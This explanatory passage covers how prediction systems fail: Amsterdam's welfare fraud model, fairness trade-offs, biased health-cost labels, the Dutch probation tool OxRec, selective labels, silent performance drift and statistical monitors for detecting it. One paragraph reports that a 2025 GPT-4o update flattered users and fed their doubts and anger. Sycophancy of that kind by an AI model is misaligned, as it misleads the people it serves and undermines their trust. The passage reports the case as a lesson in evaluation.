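More than half of the training cases were labeled "worth investigating", because someone had already picked them all out. In ordinary work, staff had flagged only about 7% of people. A score that is correct for the training cases is therefore far too high for ordinary applicants, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error.

For an applicant with facts x, the odds of being worth investigating are

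odds = [P(x | worth investigating) / P(x | not worth investigating)] × base-rate odds

where the base-rate odds are π / (1 − π) and π is the base rate. If only the base rate differs between the two populations (label shift), the fraction in brackets is the same in both, and dividing one equation by the other removes it:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from 50% to 7%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27, so the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096. An applicant just above the threshold, whom the model rated as more likely than not to need investigating, would have had about a 9% chance of needing it. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

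This calculation assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training cases and that 7% is the true rate. But 7% is only the share that staff flagged, some of them wrongly. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, put fraud at around 3% of applications. At that rate, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 4%. If the caseworkers had overlooked many problems and the true rate was 15%, the probability would be 18%.

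The assumption that nothing else differed is the least plausible. Even the training cases that turned out to be in order involved people whom someone had found suspicious. Most ordinary applicants with nothing wrong never look suspicious, so they should get lower scores and cause fewer false alarms than the formula implies. The pilot also suggests this. If the base rate had fallen to 7% and nothing else had changed, the first model's published error rates imply that only about one flag in ten would have been correct. In the pilot, the flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers were, and the caseworkers were wrong more than half the time but presumably not nine times in ten.

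The correction therefore probably exaggerates the problem, but its direction is right, and the city had the figures needed to make it before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balanced the groups among people the city had already investigated, which doesn't guarantee balance among ordinary applicants. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 117 of the women and 96 of the men. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag a woman or a man.

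### Fair by one measure and unfair by another

Amsterdam had chosen to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures are just as reasonable. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model, before reweighting:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
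| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive rate: share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be investigated than Dutch ones. But among the applicants the model flagged, it was wrong more often about those who were Dutch. A critic could therefore accuse the model of bias against either group, depending on which error rate they used.

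The conflict comes from different base rates. Wrong flags were 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of those not worth investigating, so the second group made up 13.7 / 25.9 = 53% of Dutch applicants, and the base rate was 47%. The same division gives a base rate of 60% for the non-Dutch. (Both figures are far above 7%, so these can't have been ordinary applicants.) The false-positive rate (FPR) and the false discovery rate (FDR) count the same wrong flags, which ties them together:

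FPR = sensitivity × [π / (1 − π)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)]

Suppose the city had built a model that, in each group, caught half of the cases worth investigating and was wrong in 36% of its flags. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for the others. The city could equalise the false-positive rates only by letting the share of cases caught or the share of wrong flags differ between the groups.

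A more accurate model can shrink several gaps between groups at once, and a perfect one would have no wrong flags in either group, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing the gap in one measure always widens it in another. In Amsterdam, though, reweighting did narrow the gap in wrong flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants while widening the gap in the false discovery rate. It also left full-time parents worse off relative to other applicants, an effect the city had not checked for.

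Past bias may have distorted the base rates. If caseworkers wrongly labelled more non-Dutch people as worth investigating, the 60% is too high. Caseworkers may instead have sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, which would fit the city's finding that they more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals. Fewer of those investigations would then have found anything, and the model would have learned that people who resemble Dutch applicants are a lower risk, even if the two groups made mistakes equally often.

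### What people concluded from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to defend such a biased algorithm. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, later ruled out using AI to assess applicants again. He thought the city had perhaps started with too complicated a system.

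The opponents had objected long before there were any results. The Participation Council wrote in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because so few commit fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. He would have preferred an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Measuring error rates cannot settle the separate dispute over whether a city may judge people by such predictions at all.

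Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had already measured. His point is hard to answer, and Amsterdam has several times postponed the report it promised on bias in caseworkers' decisions.

Council member Elisabeth IJmker thought the city had treated a political question, what counts as bias, as a matter of procedure. She learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. Later research supports her view. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, reviewed fairness measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that the measures can show how large a difference is, but not whether it is justified or which population to use for the comparison.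 Smart Check had this last problem, because the team balanced the model on past investigations but the people it affected were new applicants.

Officials also can't assume they know what benefit recipients would accept. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who don't receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses.

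De Koning's extra year could have allowed time to correct the threshold and run a larger test on ordinary applicants, but the city would still have had to decide which kind of error to equalise, and between which groups.

### Predicting cost and reading it as need

A system used on the people it was built for can still predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes with extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th, their own doctor decided.

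The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the label was the cost of their care. Cost is convenient because every insurer records it, and sick people tend to cost more, but it also depends on who gets care. Among the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90 versus 1.20), yet their care cost only 12% more. They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

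The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but it understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

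Checking the software against its own label would not have revealed this. Retraining on more data wouldn't have helped either, since the model would only have become better at predicting cost. The researchers had to compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the label left out. They then showed that a label combining health with cost reduced the problem. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that such label biases can be fixed, according to HealthExec. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, so the numbers may differ elsewhere.

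The programme exists to help patients who would benefit from extra care. Health systems simply assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so need isn't quite the right target either.

### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool from Oxford University, to estimate whether someone would reoffend within two years. Staff used it about 44,000 times a year, and its estimates appear in the advice that judges and prosecutors receive, according to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) by Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, which supervises the Dutch justice system. The Inspectorate describes its investigation in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

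OxRec's developers trained it on people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service used it from 2018 on prisoners, on convicted people who were not in prison, and on suspects who had not yet been convicted. It also changed the meaning of 11 of the 13 inputs. For instance, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

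The developers tested OxRec on Dutch data before the launch. The AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were too high, so they lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way. Smart Check lacked this kind of correction. The correction brings the average predicted risk closer to the observed rate, but the weight of each input still comes from data on Swedish prisoners, and the tool ranks people no better than before. The inspectors point out that the service could have retrained the model in 2017, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

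Two inputs were missing altogether. The service removed migration background to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The software also treated every person as having no severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low. Substitutions like these may be harmless for estimating a population's average risk, but they cause errors for individuals.

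Programmers had also made mistakes unrelated to Sweden. They had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and had entered a wrong weight for drug problems. The inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers and found that all the faults together changed the risk category for general reoffending in 21% of cases, usually to a lower one. The swapped formulas probably account for much of this. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, only about 6% of categories changed. The Inspectorate's press release reports errors in about a quarter of recommendations, but the simulations do not show how many real people were affected. The inspectors did not investigate how often a wrong score altered the advice or a sentence. The service has paused the tool and intends to bring it back after correcting the faults.

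### What a statement of intended use can prevent

A statement of intended use sets out the task, population and setting that the developer says a system is fit for. It can let a buyer discover a mismatch before anyone gets hurt. An agency that reads "trained on Swedish prisoners, 2001 to 2009" has a reason to test the tool on suspects before relying on it for them, and an inspector can judge the agency's use against the statement.

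But the city built Smart Check for Amsterdam welfare applications and used it for that purpose. A statement of intended use would have helped only if it had also described how the training cases were chosen and what share of them had the positive label. From "3,400 past investigations, more than half of them worth investigating", a statistician could have seen that a score of 0.56 did not mean an ordinary applicant had a 56% chance of being worth investigating.

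The hospital software also had a sensible stated purpose, and a hospital that followed it would still have sent help to the wrong patients. To prevent this, the statement would have had to name the label the software was trained to predict, which was patients' costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* says evaluators should ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Only someone who knows the field can answer, because cost data don't show who went without care.

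Publishing the facts doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. OxRec's formula, its Dutch test results and a table of the changed definitions had been public since 2019. The Algorithm Register describes the tool as one component of a probation officer's structured judgement, but the inspectors found training material that likened officers' judgement without the tool to a coin toss. Legal duties could give such statements more force. However, the probation service maintained that OxRec was not an AI system under the EU's AI Act, and the inspectors disagreed. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

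Information collected to help people can also be used to investigate them. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. In May 2025 the national audit office warned that the agency could use what these parents disclosed for fraud detection, because colleagues who look for abuse could open the advisers' notes. The agency would have to restrict access to the notes to prevent this, since the system's stated purpose does not stop investigators from reading them. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

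## Why does nobody notice when a system gets worse?

A prediction system that has become less accurate usually doesn't crash or show an error message, as ordinary software often does when it breaks. It still produces a score for every case, and the scores look as plausible as they did at launch. A fall in performance with no visible sign is called silent degradation.

Suppose a hospital uses this formula to estimate the chance that a patient will need intensive care within a day:

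log-odds = −3 + 1.5 × lactate

Here lactate is 1 if the patient's blood lactate is high and 0 if it is normal. The formula gives a patient with high lactate a risk of 18% and everyone else 4.7%. Then the laboratory starts sending its results an hour later than before, and the software enters 0 for the missing value because most patients have normal lactate. A patient with high lactate now gets 4.7% too. Nothing looks wrong to the nurse, because the arithmetic is correct and the same number has appeared beside hundreds of healthy patients.

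### Wrong inputs in a working model

Equifax, a large US credit reporting company, sold wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a fault like this. According to a consent order from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2025), Equifax put test code into a live scoring server on 17 March. The code used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate inputs that depend on the date, such as whether a person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment. Scoring models such as FICO then processed the wrong inputs as usual.

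The fault lasted until 8 April. Equifax itself found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have got worse credit offers as a result. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty, which also covers its handling of disputes and identity theft, according to the CFPB.

That March, another coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. While removing the duplicates, Equifax found 10,000 more, dating back to at least January 2020, so some had probably gone unnoticed for over two years.

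Software designed to keep working when a data source fails can also hide the failure. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that switched to stored or default values when the service supplying user profiles began to respond too slowly. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. Pandey gives no figures for this case.

### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

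Kopanitsa's study of four live systems shows how a decline can stay hidden for months. Calibration drifted in all four systems, each of which ran for 18 to 24 months and kept the same model, inputs and thresholds. System A estimated which hospital patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B estimated the risk of sepsis. System C helped specialists diagnose outpatients, and System D used measurements from scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

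| | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| System D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In System A's first six months, the fall in AUROC was within the margin of error, but the fall in the calibration slope was well outside it. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have had no reason to worry until later.

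A slope of 0.71 means that the probabilities are much too extreme. Suppose the calibration line has an intercept of 0. A stated risk of 5% corresponds to log-odds of −2.94, so the patient's actual log-odds are 0.71 × −2.94 = −2.09, which is a risk of 11%. For a patient with a stated risk of 80%, the actual risk is 73%. If the ward acts on stated risks of 10% or more, it will wrongly leave the first patient alone, and AUROC would not reveal the error.

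System A's intercept had also fallen, to −0.36, but Kopanitsa doesn't specify whether the intercept and slope come from the same fitted line. If they do, a stated risk of 5% meant an actual risk of about 8%, and a stated 80% meant 65%. If the intercept was calculated the usual way, with the slope fixed at 1, the stated risks were too high on average. The stated risks were wrong either way, but we can't tell whether staff received too few warnings or too many.

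System D fits the pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, the largest early drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope stayed close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. Someone who monitors only calibration could therefore also miss a decline.

Many developers never measure calibration, so hospitals have no baseline for later results. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues, 2026) found that only 23% of 80 studies of models for managing antibiotic resistance had assessed calibration.

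Kopanitsa also looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. In System A, the calibration slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher. The corresponding figure was 0.35 for late data and only 0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Kopanitsa could not distinguish the effect of demographics from zero in any of the four systems, and late data had no clear link with calibration in System C. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results that were not yet ready and unfinished notes.

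If this pattern holds elsewhere, it is useful, because a hospital can count missing inputs on the same day. Kopanitsa notes that most clinical systems already record this information, but that hospitals rarely analyse it in relation to model safety.

However, all four systems belonged to one healthcare organisation, and they are anonymous, so nobody can compare the results with other hospitals' experience of the same products. The links are also only associations, since missing data and miscalibration can both increase over two years without one causing the other. Kopanitsa adjusted for time in the combined analysis and found that the inputs changed before or as calibration worsened, but something else, such as new record-keeping software, could have caused both. The study also didn't examine how staff responded, so some may have noticed the decline.

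### Outcomes that arrive late

The direct way to tell whether a system has got worse is to compare its predictions with what happened. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took 1 to 3 days to reach the records for System A, 3 to 14 days for System B, 7 to 30 days for System D and 2 to 8 weeks for System C.

System C made 96,000 predictions during the study, or roughly 4,000 to 5,300 a month. If a fault had begun on 1 January, the hospital could not have checked all of January's predictions until late March. By then the system would have made about 12,000 to 16,000 predictions with the fault. Statistical alarms can shorten the wait, but they need some outcomes or a substitute for them.

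Checking a system against only the outcomes known so far can be misleading. If a patient scored by System D has a bad outcome on day 3, the hospital can record it that day, but it takes 30 days to confirm that a patient has had none. An analyst who checked after ten days, using only confirmed outcomes, would find that all of them were bad and might conclude that the system had greatly underestimated the risk. Treatment can also make a correct warning look wrong, because staff may act on the warning and prevent the outcome it predicted.

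Delay can't be the whole explanation, though, because System A's outcomes arrived the soonest of the four and it still had one of the two largest losses of calibration. Quick outcomes help only if someone has the job of comparing them with the predictions.

### Outcomes that nobody ever sees

Some outcomes never arrive. Suppose an agency is responsible for 1,000 businesses and each year inspects the 100 that a model scores as most likely to be breaking the rules. In the second year, a new kind of violation spreads among businesses with low scores:

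| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violators among the 100 inspected | 40 | 40 |
| Violators among the 900 others | 20 | 100 |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 29% |

The agency never visits the other 900 businesses, so it can fill in only the first and third rows. The model now misses 71% of violators, up from 33%, but the agency's annual report would show a stable system because its inspectors are right as often as before.

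This is the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. It is common, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, policing, financial audits and wildlife conservation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for families that an agency has decided to investigate. Amsterdam's Smart Check was also trained on such a sample.

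A lender has the opposite problem. It sees the defaults among people who got loans, so it can discover that it accepted too many bad risks, but it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose its model gives 400 rejected applicants a 25% chance of default, and the lender accepts anyone below 10%. If a better job market has cut the real figure for those 400 to 8%, the lender should now accept them all, but it can't learn this from its repayment records. Courts face a similar problem with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that if a defendant stays in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime, which are the outcomes the risk tools are supposed to predict.

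More data of the same kind won't help. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that under selective labels, a model's average loss over all applicants can't be determined without further assumptions. Lenders commonly use reject inference, which uses accepted applicants' outcomes to estimate how often rejected applicants would have defaulted. This works if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts default equally often. But a loan officer may have rejected someone for an unrecorded reason, and the lender can't test the assumption without lending to some of the people it would otherwise reject.

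*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. Reweighting, for example, needs at least a few cases of each type. If a lender rejects everyone with a certain kind of credit history, it has no repayment records from that group to reweight. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could help if the experts are right, but it would also copy any mistake they all share.

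The simplest remedy is to check some unselected cases at random. If the agency inspected 50 of the 900 other businesses each year, it would expect to find about one violator in the first year and five or six in the second. The sample is small, but the increase would give the agency a reason to look further. A lender could also approve a few random applicants and accept the losses. Random selection is much harder to justify for bail, or for medical tests that carry risks.

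### Averages that hide a group

Even when outcome data are complete and timely, an average can hide a failure in a small group. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, the study of three surgical models mentioned earlier, women accounted for about 9% of the 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. If a model's accuracy had fallen by 10 percentage points for women and stayed the same for men, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.9 points.

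*Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that a model that predicted pneumonia became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more for Black patients. Automatic corrections based on the whole population improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap. A hospital that watched only the overall figure would have seen the improvement but not the remaining gap.

A shrinking gap between groups can also hide a decline. In the same pneumonia model, the difference in calibration between men and women shrank over the years because calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. A hospital needs to see each group's results as well as the difference between them.

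### Language models with good test results

Language models also get worse without a change in the figures that their developers track, but one piece of evidence for this is weak. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites what it calls empirical data from Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of a system's outputs collapsed. These data come from a simulation. Pandey generated artificial outputs for five weekly periods, reduced the number of output categories from 20 to 3, and deliberately held accuracy in that range. Because the simulation assumed flat accuracy, it can't show how often accuracy stays flat in live systems when the variety of outputs collapses.

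Bajaj also classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent. That figure is not an estimate of how often AI failures go unnoticed, because the collection includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI, and can't include failures that nobody discovered.

Developers' accounts of their own mistakes are better evidence. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first fault initially sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company's tests did not pick up the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The fault also affected some users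 more than the low initial average suggested, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

Something similar happened in April 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers spent several weeks testing an instruction to keep answers short, found no loss of quality, and released it. While investigating users' complaints, they ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction four days after its release.

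In OpenAI's case, users' own ratings were among the figures that looked good. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. No pre-launch test specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

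In all of these cases, people could notice the problem by reading the answers. But a nurse who sees a 5% risk on a screen can't tell by reading it that it should be 11%. Most patients at either risk level will be fine, so she can't tell from the patient's outcome either.

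## How can falling performance be detected statistically?

A decline in performance is visible only in the error rate over many cases. Statistical methods for detecting it need anywhere from zero to thousands of labelled cases, but those that use fewer labels require more assumptions about what has changed.

### How many labelled cases a check needs

Suppose a hospital draws n labelled cases at random and counts the share that the system got wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is far from the true error rate:

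P(the two differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

To get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital sets both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

A margin of one point would take about 18,400 cases.

The 738 cases have to come from the population the hospital wants to check. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, a random sample would need about 14,800 labelled cases (738 / 0.05). The outpatient system in Kopanitsa's study took roughly three to four months to make that many predictions. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the condition, so if 3% of patients have it, the hospital would need about 24,600 patients.

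Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it is conservative. If the error rate is near 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of about 140 cases for a margin of 5 points. But that margin is very wide for such a system, since the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the hospital tests a new sample every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

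The risk of a false alarm keeps growing even if each month's test includes all the earlier cases, though it grows more slowly because the tests overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average they knew. They calculated an ordinary lower bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, at 100 points between the 20th case and the 1,000th. At any single point it was wrong about as often as intended, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

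The hospital could make each test stricter, so that the chances of a false alarm add up to only 5%. If it halves the allowed false-alarm rate with each test, starting from 2.5%, the rate for the tenth test is only 0.005%, and that test will miss all but drastic declines. Reducing the rate more slowly helps, but it still wastes information because it doesn't account for how much the tests overlap.

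### Monitoring after every case

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a monitor that the hospital can consult as often as it likes. The hospital first chooses a tolerance, which is the extra error it is willing to accept. The null hypothesis, which stands until there is strong evidence against it, is

error rate in use ≤ error rate at launch + tolerance

Nobody knows either rate exactly, so the alarm compares two bounds. It sounds when

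L_t > U + tolerance

U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate at launch, and L_t is a lower bound on the error rate in use after t labelled cases. L_t belongs to a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct together with a stated probability. A false alarm can happen only if U or one of the L_t is wrong. If U has a 5% chance of being wrong and the sequence has a 5% chance of containing any wrong bound, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

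One way to build a confidence sequence is through betting. Suppose the system was wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases at launch, the upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm line is 17.5%. Imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the error rate is above that line. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.825, and each right one multiplies it by 0.825. If the error rate is exactly 17.5%, the game is fair, because

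0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most one in 20. If the gambler reaches €20, the error rate is probably above the threshold, and the alarm sounds. The bound L_t is the lowest error rate that such a bet has not yet ruled out.

If the error rate jumps to 30% when the betting starts, the gambler needs about 65 labelled cases to reach €20. If it rises only to 20%, the gambler needs about 1,400, even with well-chosen stakes. A rise to 16% exceeds the tolerance but will probably never set off the alarm, because the line includes 2.5 percentage points for uncertainty about the error rate at launch. More labelled cases at launch would lower the line.

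This monitor separates harmful shifts from harmless ones by counting errors, so a change in the patients that causes no extra errors does not affect it. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it, with a tolerance of 10 points, on a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. They blurred the images, added zigzag lines or moved the digit within the frame. Only moving the digit was consistently harmful, though it looks the least serious to a person. In another test, a system gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently pushed its coverage below the tolerated level.

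The simple bets assume that the error rate is constant. When the rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent drop in performance. If the error rate is 10% for 20,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 12,000 cases to reach 17.5%. The hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new test every day and responding to the first alarm from any of them. If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

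The guarantee still holds when labels arrive late, but the alarm is delayed. The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that get labels, so missed cases can go undetected if they are of a kind that doesn't get labeled.

### Adding labels from another model

A second model can label thousands of cases cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct for those mistakes. For each period, they estimate the system's average loss as

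estimate = η × A + B − η × C

A is the system's average loss on the unlabelled cases, measured against the second model's labels. B and C are both its average loss on the labelled cases, but B is measured against the true labels and C against the second model's. The number η sets how much weight the second model's labels get, and when η is zero, only the true labels count.

Suppose η is 1 and the second model flags the system's predictions as wrong on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled scans. On another 100 scans with true labels, the system is wrong on 14%, but the second model flags only 9%. The second model therefore underestimates the error rate on the labelled scans by 5 percentage points, and adding this correction gives an estimate of 12 + (14 − 9) = 17%.

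A and C are the same judgement applied to two random samples of the same patients, so on average they cancel out and leave B, which is correct on average. A poor second model can therefore make the estimate noisier but can't bias it. Zhang and colleagues build a confidence sequence from these estimates and prove that the limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, as long as η for each period depends only on earlier data.

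How much the second model helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the losses it implies and the true ones. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases and the best choice of η, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one and a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.54, so 100 true labels give about as much precision as 185 would alone. With a correlation of 0.3, they give only about as much as 109 would.

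The measured gains were modest. At each step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones:

| | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by about 20% for the photographs and 12% for the language model. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm for the photographs during the test. For the language model, alarms came earlier with better labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital. A stricter limit would make every alarm later.

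### Comparing inputs

If no true labels are available, the hospital can at least check whether its patients still resemble the training population. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides a variable into ranges and adds up, over all of them,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 50%, the PSI for these two age groups is 0.17. Analysts often treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and higher values as a large one.

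But inputs can change a lot without a large change in performance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would be admitted, then tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, but most of the decline in performance came between 2020 and 2022. An alarm based on that variable would have been on almost constantly, so it could not have shown when the decline began.

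Significance tests are even more prone to this problem, because in a large sample they detect trivial differences. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Monitors can also miss very large shifts. A conformal test martingale uses the nonconformity scores from conformal prediction to test whether new cases still resemble the old ones. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example in which the averages of two related quantities change greatly but the distribution of the scores stays exactly the same, so the monitor does not detect the shift. The shift does not harm the predictor in this example, because the score is the probability density that an ideal predictor gave to the true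 outcome, and an unchanged distribution of scores means the predictor is doing as well as before.

### Watching for disagreement between models

Disagreement between models is a more direct sign of trouble than a change in inputs. Models that fit the same training data can still differ about unfamiliar patients, as the section on uncertainty explained. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into an alarm called D3M:

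1. Train the system so that its last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case. Drawing from that range produces many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Take a sample of familiar cases that were not used in training, and find how often each alternative set disagrees with the system's own predictions. Record the highest rate, and repeat with many samples.
3. In use, collect a sample of new cases of the same size and find the highest rate of disagreement in the same way.
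4. Sound the alarm if this rate is higher than, for example, 90% of those recorded for familiar cases.

With that setting, the false-alarm rate is about 10% if the patients haven't changed. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on data where performance was known to fall. With samples of 50 new cases, the methods detected the fall this often:

| | Heart patients at different hospitals | A newly collected set of photographs | Tissue slides from different hospitals |
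|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| A classifier that tries to tell new cases from old | 98% | 4% | 59% |

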